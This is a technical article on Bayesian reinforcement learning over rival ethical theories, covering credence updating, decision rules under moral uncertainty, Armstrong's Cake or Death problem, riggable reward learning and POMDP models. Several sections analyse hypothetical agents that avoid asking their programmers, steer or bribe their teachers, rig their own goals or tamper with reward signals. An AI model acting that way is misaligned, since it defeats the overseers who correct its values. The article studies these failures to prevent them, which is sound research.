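# Bayesian reinforcement learning over rival ethical utility functions

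## How an agent could learn an ethical theory from rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting and receiving numbers, called rewards. In most of the field, the rewards represent what the designers want, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. In Bayesian reinforcement learning over rival ethical utility functions, the agent does not know which ethical theory is right and treats the rewards as evidence about which one is. It gives each candidate theory a probability and revises these probabilities as it observes rewards, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new data. It then has to act under whatever uncertainty remains.

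Learning more facts about the world may not remove moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know everything about what the money would do and still not know whether she has to give it away. The book is about how someone in her position should choose, given the probabilities she already assigns to different moral views. Apart from a short argument that people should be fairly unsure of their moral views, it leaves open what those probabilities should be. An agent that learns from rewards also needs a way to determine them.

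### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, define it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" marks an assumption, namely that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, in each state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value of

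$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

An agent that is still learning needs a policy that depends on its whole history, since its beliefs do.

Suppose an agent has promised to meet someone at noon. On the way it passes two people who need help, but helping them would make it miss the appointment. The state records the time, the two people and the outstanding promise, which has to be included because an MDP keeps no other record of the past. The actions are to walk on or to help. Afterwards a bystander presses "approve" or "disapprove", and the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0. An ordinary reinforcement learner would learn only which action earns more approvals.

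### Two theories as scoring functions

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) represents rival ethical theories by replacing the MDP's single reward function with a separate function for each theory. Each function scores every transition for choiceworthiness, the philosophical term for how strong the reasons are for choosing an option. A policy is optimal under a given theory if it maximises the sum of that theory's scores over time.

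Two crude utility functions are enough for the promise example. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on well-being, so let utility under theory U be the number of people who benefit, which is 2 if the agent helps and 1 if it walks on and keeps its appointment. Deontologists judge acts by whether they respect certain rules, so let utility under theory D be −1 if the agent helps, because that breaks the promise, and 0 if it walks on.

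Real theories are harder to express as utility functions. The Ten Commandments assign no numbers to options, as Makins (2025) points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, and do not even rank options by how well they satisfy the list. A second difficulty is that a single score per action can record which action is right overall, but not the reasons behind that verdict. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) consider someone who can keep a promise to have dinner with a friend only by letting a child drown. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise still counts for something, which is why the rescuer may feel the need to apologise to the friend. Most deontologists would also let a promise give way when a life is at stake, so a serious version of D would need far more than one rule.

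### Credences and Bayes' theorem

An agent's credence in a theory is the probability it gives to that theory being right. Somebody has to supply its prior credences, the ones it holds before the data come in. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, read a credence mainly as the share of a population that endorses the theory. Bayesian updating fits credence as a probability, because evidence might settle a designer's uncertainty between U and D, whereas one more approving bystander does not change an even split in a society's views.

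Write $u$ for a theory, and $P(u)$ for the prior credence in it. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and observes reward $r$, its posterior credence is

$$P(u \mid s,a,r) = \frac{P(r \mid s,a,u)\,P(u)}{\sum_{v} P(r \mid s,a,v)\,P(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all the theories under consideration. The term $P(r \mid s,a,u)$ is the likelihood: the probability of that reward if $u$ is right. For a run of rewards the agent multiplies the likelihoods together, provided that each reward depends only on its own state and action and on which theory is right.

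To update its belief in an ethical theory, the agent needs a likelihood, which a scoring function does not contain. U ranks helping above walking on, but that ranking doesn't determine how often a bystander will press "approve". The agent also needs a hypothesis about where the rewards come from, for instance that bystanders mostly recognise the right action and sometimes err. Given that hypothesis, approval is likely if helping is right and less likely if it is wrong. Without some such link, each reward would have the same probability under both theories, and the formula would return the prior unchanged no matter how many approvals the agent received. The agent therefore always tests an ethical theory together with an assumption about the people who give the rewards.

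### One update, worked through

Let the agent start with a credence of 0.5 in each theory. It helps the two people and breaks its promise. Suppose that, with the assumption about bystanders in place, U predicts approval with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.3. The bystander approves, and the credence in U becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.727.$$

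Some days later a like case comes up, the agent breaks its promise again, and this time the bystander disapproves. U had given disapproval a probability of 0.2 and D had given it 0.7. The old posterior now serves as the prior:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.727}{0.2 \times 0.727 + 0.7 \times 0.273} \approx 0.432.$$

A disapproval shifts the agent's beliefs more than an approval does. An approval multiplies the odds on U by 8/3 and a disapproval multiplies them by 2/7, so one of each turns even odds into 16 to 21. Over a long run, the agent becomes nearly certain of U if the approval rate is above about 56 per cent, and of D if it is below. If the true rate is 60 per cent, the agent therefore becomes nearly certain of U, even though neither theory predicted that rate. This is the problem of misspecification, in which none of the hypotheses is true.

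U and D also score lies, gifts and rescues, so a credence that the agent formed on broken promises applies to those cases too, unlike a simple tally of approvals. People seem to learn at a comparably general level. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave participants 13 realistic dilemmas in a row and showed them the outcome of each choice before the next. In one dilemma, participants imagined being on a sinking ferry where a man frozen with fear was blocking the only ladder, and decided whether they would push him off. Half the participants always saw good outcomes from breaking the moral rule for the greater good, and the other half always saw bad ones. In the first experiment, with 387 people, the share who chose the cost–benefit option rose from 51.8 to 68.2 per cent in the first group and fell from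 55.7 to 44.3 per cent in the second. In later experiments the learning carried over to real donation decisions.

Maier and colleagues fit several models to this behaviour, including a Bayesian one that estimates how likely each strategy is to lead to a good outcome. They rightly warn against reading the strategies as ethical theories. A utilitarian can follow rules because doing so leads to good outcomes, and may rely on them more after seeing a calculation go wrong. The participants also judged for themselves which outcomes were good, so they began with a standard of goodness, whereas the agent with U and D has to learn which standard is right.

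### Three ways to act on a posterior

After the second reaction, the agent assigns probability 0.432 to U and 0.568 to D. A third pair of strangers now needs help. Bayes' theorem only updates the probabilities, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing what to do.

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent takes the action that its most probable theory ranks highest. It ignores the scores from all the other theories, even when those scores differ greatly between actions.

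Under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the agent multiplies each theory's score for an option by its credence in that theory, adds up the products and takes the option with the largest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of MEC as their default, but the sum makes sense only if the theories' scores are on a common scale.

In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the agent picks one theory at random, with probability equal to its posterior credence in that theory, and acts as if the theory were true. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) treat this as drawing an action from the agent's beliefs about which action is optimal.

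With the scores given above, helping scores one point more than walking on under U and one point less under D, so under both My Favourite Theory and MEC the agent should keep its promise this time. The sampler helps with probability 0.432. My Favourite Theory and MEC can recommend different acts when the stakes differ between theories. Makins imagines a lottery winner with a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in one that gives special weight to family. Under the impartial theory, a gift to the Malaria Consortium, a charity, scores 1,000 and a gift to relatives scores 10. Under the family theory, the same gifts score 40 and 60.

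| Rule | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The family theory is likelier (0.6 against 0.4) | Family |
| MEC | 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, against 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40 | Charity |
| Posterior sampling | A random draw between the two theories | Charity with probability 0.4, family with probability 0.6 |

Makins considers MEC's sensitivity to stakes an advantage, and compares it to wearing a seatbelt against an unlikely crash. The same sensitivity lets a theory that the agent thinks almost certainly false determine the choice, if the values it assigns are large enough. Drawing lots limits that influence, since a theory with a credence of 0.01 is followed one time in a hundred whatever values it assigns. But by the standard of expected choiceworthiness, the lottery is worth 0.4 × 424 + 0.6 × 40 = 193.6, less than half of what MEC achieves. Someone who accepts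 that standard needs a further reason to draw lots. The usual reason is that an agent that samples will sometimes act on hypotheses it thinks less likely and observe the results.

### Who has built which part

In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed an agent that updates its probabilities over candidate ethical utility functions and maximises their weighted average. Abel and colleagues then treated the right function as a hidden part of the agent's environment, in a partially observable MDP, so that the agent could include learning about ethics in its plans. Their toy agent updates a prior and acts on the result. However, it learns from a truthful answer to a question, whereas the full scheme would use rewards, and its candidate utility functions are a few stipulated payoffs.

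Ecoffet and Lehman represent ethical theories as scoring functions and test several ways of combining them on small trolley problems. They keep the credences in the theories fixed and suggest revising them from experience as future research. Their policies take the credences as an input, so a designer can change them without retraining the agent, and a Bayesian posterior could be supplied the same way. But they do not provide the likelihood needed to compute that posterior. Research on inaccurate reward signals and on moral intuitions as data is relevant to that gap. Posterior sampling comes from statistics, where it is valued for its low regret, the value lost compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start.

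Newer systems mostly revise or rank moral views without Bayes' theorem. Szabo and Modgil lower the credence in a theory in contexts that make it unreliable. For example, a small firefighting robot with little time to compute should give utilitarian forecasts less weight. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the agent learns from a moral judge's corrections by adding rules and changing their order of priority. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) handles several moral theories in an MDP, but stakeholders rank them. Knoks and Slavkovik examine three reinforcement-learning approaches: that of Abel and colleagues, a system that learns constraints from demonstrations, and one with a fixed order of values. No system that joins every step had been found by October 2026, though the work is scattered over several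 fields and one may exist.

The closest existing work is a model of how agents learn social norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) simulate agents in an orchard beside a river that needs cleaning. Each agent has a prior over 68 possible norms, such as a duty on cleaners to act when the river is more than 30 per cent polluted. It watches the other agents and updates by Bayes' theorem, using a likelihood that treats violations as improbable because it assumes the others plan to comply. It then obeys either every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold or a set of norms sampled from the posterior. The agents learn which rules a group follows rather than which theory of what is right is correct, and they learn this from other agents' behaviour rather than from reward, which represents what each agent wants for itself.

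The results show two problems that carry over to ethics. The first is that an agent can infer norms that don't exist. A learner watching three experienced agents picked up most of their five norms within 300 steps, but only about a third of the norms it had accepted by then were in force. This was partly because it mistook regularities for rules. The river was always clean, so it inferred a ban on moving about while the river was dirty. The second problem is that sampling can interrupt duties. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a fresh draw at every step. Oldenburg and Tan's agents kept each draw for ten steps, but they still abandoned half-finished duties when the next draw left them out. Over several generations the population lost all its original obligations, and Oldenburg and Tan name these interruptions as a possible cause.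 An agent that draws between U and D would be exposed to the same problem, since a promise takes time to keep and a new draw can come before the agent has kept it.

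## Armstrong's Cake or Death problem

An agent that learns ethics while it acts can influence what evidence it gets, for example by choosing whom to ask or by asking nobody. Stuart Armstrong showed that some agents with credences over ethical utility functions would use this power to avoid learning what is right. The kind of agent he examined goes back to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011).

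### Dewey's value learner

Dewey gives the agent a pool of candidate utility functions, and a rule that assigns them probabilities on the basis of everything the agent has done and observed. At each step the agent takes the action

$$\arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid h_{\text{past}}, a) \sum_u P_2(u \mid h)\,u(h),$$

where "arg max" picks out the action $a$ for which the rest of the expression is largest. Each $h$ is a complete history, running from the agent's first action to its last. $P_1$ is the probability that the history so far will turn into $h$ if the agent now does $a$. The number $u(h)$ is the score of that history under utility function $u$, and $P_2(u \mid h)$ is the credence the agent would have in $u$ at the end of it. The inner sum is therefore a credence-weighted score, as in MEC. However, the credences are the ones the agent would hold after learning everything that history has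 to teach it, so it judges each possible future by the values it would have by then.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses almost the same formula, with possible worlds $w$ in place of histories:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid e, a) \sum_u u(w)\,P(C(u) \mid w).$$

Here $e$ is the evidence so far and $C(u)$ is the statement that $u$ is the correct utility function. "Correct" means only that the agent's programming makes $u$ count as correct, since Armstrong takes no position on whether there are moral truths. Neither author says where the probabilities should come from. Dewey calls designing them crucial and far from trivial, and Cake or Death shows how the design can go wrong.

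### Why the agent refuses to ask

The problem takes its name from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two ethical theories. Each cake it bakes has a utility of 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, while each killing has a utility of 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer which theory is right. Asking does not reduce its utility, and it will treat the answer as final.

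If the agent doesn't ask, killing scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and baking scores 0.5, so it kills. If it asks and considers both answers equally likely, its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. An agent that applies the formula correctly will therefore ask, as Armstrong's earlier blog post *Cake, or death!* points out. An agent can get this wrong in two ways.

The first comes from a small change to the formula, in which some designers replace $P(C(u) \mid w)$, the credence in $u$ given how the world turns out, with $P(C(u) \mid e, a)$, the credence given only the present evidence and the action. The agent knows that it will bake a cake if it hears "cake" and kill three people if it hears "death", but it now scores both outcomes using its present even credences. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from killing three people without asking. Armstrong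 calls this the naive version. The agent resists learning because it expects its future self to act on values that it doesn't yet hold.

In the sophisticated version, the agent uses the correct formula and has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake", but its credences stay at 0.5 until it hears the answer. If it asks, it will make one cake, which it will then value at 1. If it doesn't ask, killing three people has an expected value of 1.5, so it avoids the question and kills them. The two scores are the same as in the naive version, but here the agent values the future cake in full. Its mistake is to keep a credence of 0.5 in death when it already knows the answer will be "cake".

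The agent may refuse to ask even when it isn't certain of the answer. If it expects "cake" with probability $q$ but its credences stay at 0.5, asking is worth $q + 3(1-q)$, so it will refuse to ask whenever $q$ is above 0.75. The agent can also overvalue asking. If it could bake three cakes or kill one person, hearing "cake" would raise its score from 1.5 to 3, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear an answer it could already predict.

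Armstrong lists subtler ways for an agent to steer what it learns. It could question someone who is tired, or word a question to suggest the answer. It could also choose its examples. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from a few such judgements could ask about whichever case would lead it to the theory that is easier for it to satisfy.

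### The missing condition

Abel and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. In the naive version, the agent's objective, the weighted sum of utility functions, changes as it learns, and the agent can foresee that the new objective will lead to choices that are poor by the present one. In the sophisticated version, the agent's predictions about the world can be inconsistent with its credences in the theories, so that it predicts an observation without drawing the moral conclusion that the observation would support.

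The second is a mistake in probability. Armstrong's agent would treat the answer "cake" as conclusive if it heard it, but it ignores that answer when it only predicts it. If the programmer always tells the truth, the probability of hearing "cake" must equal the credence that cakes are right. An agent that is sure of the answer should therefore already be sure about cakes, and it will bake one whether or not it asks. If the programmer would say "cake" whatever was right, the answer is not evidence, so the credences should stay even and the agent will kill three people whether or not it asks. Neither agent gains anything by refusing to ask, though the second is still dangerous.

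Conservation of expected evidence, a rule Armstrong takes from another blog post, excludes this combination. It requires an agent's current credence to equal the average of the credences it might hold after an observation, weighted by how likely each is. The promise-breaking agent of the previous section obeys the rule. It gave theory U a credence of 0.5 and expected approval with probability 0.55. Approval would raise the credence to 0.727 and disapproval would lower it to 0.222, and 0.55 × 0.727 + 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.5. The agent can be sure that its credence will change, but the expected change is zero.

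For a learner of values, Armstrong turns this into "conservation of expected ethics":

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and } a.$$

The agent's actions must not change its expected credence in any utility function. Dewey had already said in a footnote that an agent can't purposely raise or lower these probabilities if they obey the axioms of probability. But the formula uses two distributions, $P_1$ and $P_2$, which a designer can choose separately. In the sophisticated version, both are valid probability distributions, but the expected credence in the cake theory is 1 if the agent asks and 0.5 if it doesn't. The axioms allow this unless the designer also requires that the agent's actions have no effect on which theory is right.

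Even this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, cakes or deaths, and will find out which is easier before it acts. With even credences, it expects to score 1.5 if it doesn't ask which is right. It also expects that a reliable source, if asked, would say the harder option is right. It would then make one of those and score 1, so it avoids asking. The condition still holds because the set-up is symmetrical, so the agent's expected credence in each theory is 0.5 whether or not it asks. But given that cakes are easier, asking lowers its expected credence that cakes are right from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires expected credences to stay the same given any fact. An agent that meets this stricter condition already believes that if cakes are easier, they are wrong, so it gains nothing by not asking. Armstrong did not know how to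 build such an agent in general and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful. Abel and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the right theory as a hidden fact about the environment.

When the right theory is fixed in advance and an honest answer would reveal it, a free question can't lower the expected score. An agent that asks can choose the best action for each theory separately, whereas an agent that doesn't ask has to choose one action for all of them:

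$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_u[u(a)] \le \mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_a u(a)\big].$$

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a short proof of this for an MDP agent that does not know its reward function. If the agent has credence $q$ in the cake theory, the left side is the larger of $q$ and $3(1-q)$, and the right side is their sum.

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result about free evidence in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions the result needs, including that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the relevant states. The sophisticated agent violates that condition because asking changes the probability that cakes are right.

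London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem for values. Under broad conditions, an agent that is unsure how to value its options gains in expectation by pausing to examine them more finely. In their example, an arborist and a baker dispute a rare orange and discover on reflection that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. The theorem depends on a reflection principle, under which the value an agent gives an option now must equal the average of the values it expects to give it after reflection. Armstrong's agent values killing at 1.5 and knows it would value killing at 0 after asking, so the theorem does not apply. London and Mohseni also model agents that draw finer distinctions among their options, rather than agents that find out which of several theories is right.

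### Making the agent indifferent

Since he could not say how to build an agent that meets his own condition, Armstrong turned to a cruder design that drops the credences altogether. The agent maximises one utility function $u$ until a signal tells it to switch to another, $v$. At the switch, its total score becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{switch}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no switch}).$$

The second term cancels what the agent expects to gain from having the new function, and the third makes up for what it loses by giving up the old one. Say the agent favours killing and expects a score of 3, and the programmer switches it to cakes. Baking a cake gives it 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, the same as it would have had without the switch. It therefore has no reason to prevent the switch or to bring it about. After the switch, only $v$ depends on its actions, so it bakes.

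Armstrong calls this changing total a meta utility function, a name that Abel and colleagues use for the original weighted sum. An indifferent agent will not manipulate its teachers, but it also has no incentive to learn from them. It would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its current values. These are serious drawbacks in an agent meant to find out which ethical theory is right.

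### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) states the problem more generally. It defines a learning process as any rule that gives each candidate function a probability once a history is complete. The paper calls the candidates reward functions, but each one scores whole histories, as an ethical utility function can.

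A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right function depends only on the environment, meaning the full set of facts about how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. The history then serves only as evidence about which environment $\mu$ the agent is in:

$$P(u \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(u \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

A reader of *Cake, or death!* had suggested a similar fix in the comments. Armstrong's worlds included only what actually happens, so a world in which the agent never asks the programmer contained no answer. The reader argued that the problem seemed to go away if each world also specified what the programmer would say if asked.

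A process is unriggable if the expected result of learning is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Formally,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_{\text{past}}, \pi) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\,u$$

must not depend on the policy $\pi$. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a policy can't change the agent's prior over environments. The reverse does not hold.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent it asks tells it. The banker function yields 10 and the doctor function yields 1. If the parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know which career they will name, the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If all four combinations of answers are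 equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". But it is still influenceable, because whenever the parents disagree, the result depends on which parent the child asked, so no fact about the world determines which career was right.

An agent can benefit from manipulating a learning process even when the process is unriggable. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. By default it will want its own side to win, but before the toss it can make itself want its own side to lose. Either way, there is an even chance that it will end up wanting White to win. It chooses the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. This violates Armstrong's stricter 2015 condition, because the action changes what the agent will want given that the coin lands heads.

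Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same expected results and so the same best policy. This equivalence offers limited reassurance. For the child with four equally likely combinations, the counterpart includes a function equal to one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which neither parent would ever name. The chess agent's best policy is still to reverse its goal.

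Riggable processes can lead to worse results. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under both functions. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Yet asking her is the worse choice under either function.

To test these predictions, Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. A standard agent accepted the answer of the first parent it reached, and kept even credences if it reached neither. A "counterfactual" agent pursued whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. Its learning is uninfluenceable because its actions can't change what she would have said. The scores below are calculated with the mother's answer as the correct one.

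| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
| The same as each other, either answer equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

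The second row shows the Cake or Death problem again. The standard agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but as long as it asked neither, it still valued the money at half of 10. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation.

The counterfactual agent does well partly because its designers decided beforehand to trust the mother's word. For rival ethical theories, somebody would likewise have to decide whose judgement to trust, and under what conditions. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so a designer who wants an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal in advance.

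The designer of an agent that weighs U against D has to decide whether a bystander's approval is evidence about which theory is right or is what makes a theory right. If it is evidence, a bribe is useless to the agent, because a bribed bystander will approve regardless of which theory is true. If approval makes a theory right, the agent can choose its own ethics by choosing whom to bribe.

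## The right ethics as a hidden fact

A bystander's approval can be evidence about ethics only if there is a fact about which ethics is right. In the model by Abel and colleagues, one ethical utility function is the true one, and it is a part of the environment's state that the agent cannot observe. The agent can still learn about it indirectly, much as a robot lost in an office building works out which corridor it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with such a robot, and the same mathematics covers both cases.

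### Acting without seeing the state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has the states, actions, transition function $T$, reward function and discount factor of an MDP. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(\omega \mid s', a)$, which gives the probability of observing $\omega$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Since the agent does not know the state, it holds a belief $b$, which gives a probability to every state it might be in. After action $a$ and observation $\omega$, its new belief is

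$$b'(s') = \frac{O(\omega \mid s', a)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(\omega \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the agent to each state. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a row of four squares and can tell only whether it is on the third, which is its goal. It starts with a probability of one third for each of the other squares and tries to move east. The move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west, and a wall stops it at either end. If it doesn't see the goal, its beliefs for the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. Not seeing the goal is evidence that the robot didn't start on the second square, because from there it would probably have reached the goal.

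For ethics, each state can be a pair $(x, u)$, where $x$ covers the ordinary facts and $u$ is the right ethical utility function. The agent's actions can change $x$ but never $u$. If the agent can see $x$, and $x$ changes in the same way whichever theory is right, the update reduces to

$$b'(u) \propto O(\omega \mid x', u, a)\,b(u).$$

This is the calculation that the promise-breaking agent made with theories U and D, and the observation function is its likelihood.

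The POMDP's reward function is the true ethical utility function, and the agent never sees its values. The 1 or 0 from a bystander's button would count only as an observation. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a clever enough reward maximiser would tamper with its own reward signal. Abel and colleagues reply that his argument applies to an agent that maximises the rewards it observes, whereas theirs maximises the value of the hidden function itself. Such an agent would gain nothing by pressing the "approve" button, provided its observation function treats the agent's own presses as uninformative.

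Somebody still has to write that observation function and list the candidate utility functions. Abel and colleagues expect existing methods to help, including algorithms that infer values from demonstrations, human feedback or ordinary language.

### Why the agent has no motive to avoid an answer

Armstrong's naive agent refused to ask because it scored its future choices by its present mixture of values. In the POMDP, learning changes the agent's estimate of the score but not the scoring function. The expected score of an action is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this doesn't reward the agent for believing pleasant things, as long as it computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, because the beliefs then match the real chances.

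Their analysis also shows why free evidence can't hurt. A policy tree is a complete plan for a fixed number of steps: it names a first action and then, for each possible observation, what to do next. If tree $p$ is worth $V_p(s)$ in state $s$, it is worth $\sum_s b(s)V_p(s)$ to an agent with belief $b$. For two states, this is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of them. An agent that picks the best tree for its belief gets

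$$V(b) = \max_p \sum_s b(s)\,V_p(s),$$

which is the upper edge of all those lines. That edge is convex, so it sags in the middle, where the agent is unsure, and is higher towards the ends. An observation that leaves the state unchanged splits the belief $b$ into several possible new beliefs $b_\omega$ whose average is $b$. For a convex function,

$$\sum_\omega \Pr(\omega)\,V(b_\omega) \ge V(b),$$

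so the agent can't expect to lose by looking. It gains only if some observation would change its plan.

This extends the inequality for a perfectly honest answer to evidence of any quality. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of Good's 1967 proof in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, who asked why people prefer probabilities based on more data. Good's proof covers propositions that the agent learns for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves the same result for agents whose new evidence is uncertain.

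The argument needs $u$ to be a fact that the agent's actions can't alter. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever function someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago has a fixed fact to learn. If it is told to maximise the function that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself. Calling a problem a POMDP does not guarantee that the fact is fixed. Armstrong and colleagues say their own gridworld agent, which took the money without asking its parents, works in a POMDP. But its beliefs changed by a rule they had stipulated, so it could predict an answer without believing it.

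### Cake or Death with a fixed objective

Abel and colleagues' version of Cake or Death keeps Armstrong's payoffs and has three states. Baking is right in "cake", killing is right in "death", and either act leads to "end". Asking a companion reveals the state without changing it. If the agent gives "cake" and "death" equal credence, baking at once scores 0.5, killing at once scores 1.5 and asking first scores 2. Armstrong's formula gives the same scores when the agent applies it correctly.

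The agent asks because the answer raises its expected utility from 1.5 to 2, a gain of 0.5. For a credence $q$ in cakes, the gain is the smaller of $q$ and $3(1-q)$. It peaks at 0.75 when $q$ is 0.75, where baking and killing have equal expected utility, and falls to zero when the agent is certain.

A companion who is sometimes wrong is worth less. If the companion is right nine times in ten, asking yields 1.8. If the companion is right between one time in four and three times in four, asking yields 1.5, the same as killing three people without asking, because the agent does at least as well by killing them whatever the companion says. If the companion is right less than one time in four, asking helps again, since the agent can do the opposite of what it hears.

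The agent's choice also depends on the penalty for asking. van Otterlo (2017), in *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, rebuilt the problem in a logic programming language, extended it to seven possible victims, and found that the agent kills them if the penalty is 20. A fixed objective removes the incentive to stay ignorant, but in the three-victim version, an agent with an even prior will still kill all three if the penalty is above 0.5.

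Knoks and Slavkovik find the moral theory in this example very odd, since it makes killing three people the best action in one of the two states. They compare the case to that of someone who is unsure whether rationality requires eating nutritious food or committing suicide, and who sensibly asks first. They also object that a policy can maximise expected reward without being moral, so the agent's policy is only incidentally moral. That objection is weakened by the fact that the reward in this model is itself the moral score, but it is still an open question whether an agent that doesn't know the right theory ought to maximise an expected moral score. Abel and colleagues' agent follows MEC over several steps, so it depends on a common scale for the theories. For example, if each cake were worth 10 instead of 1, an agent that could not ask would bake.

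### The Burning Room

In Abel and colleagues' second problem, a human sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The object could be a can of soda or a beloved pet, and the robot doesn't know whether the human cares more about the object or about the robot. A short route leads through the fire, if there is one, and the fire destroys the robot with probability 0.7. A long route avoids the fire, but there is a 0.05 chance that the object burns before the robot arrives. The robot can also ask the human which they value more.

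| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| The object is safe, by the short route | 10 |
| The object is safe, by the long route | 6 |
| The fire destroys the object | −10 |
| The fire destroys the robot, and the human values the object more | −5 |
| The fire destroys the robot, and the human values the robot more | −20 |
| The robot asks | −0.5 |

If there is no fire, the short route is worth 10 whatever the human prefers, so the robot has no reason to ask. If there is a fire, Abel and colleagues value the long route at 5.7. They value the short route at −11 if the human prefers the robot and at 6.5 if the human prefers the object. Asking reduces the value by 0.5 but lets the robot take the better route, so they conclude that the robot should ask first if there is a fire.

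Their figures don't support this conclusion if the robot considers both possibilities equally likely. Without discounting, asking is then worth −0.5 + 0.5 × 5.7 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 5.6, and the long route is worth 5.7. If $p$ is the robot's credence that the human values the object more, asking is worth $5.2 + 0.8p$, which exceeds 5.7 only if $p$ is above 0.625. Above about 0.97, the robot should take the short route without asking. Discounting makes asking even less attractive, because asking delays the rescue. Abel and colleagues averaged the values over a prior for Cake or Death, but they neither state a prior nor average the values for this problem.

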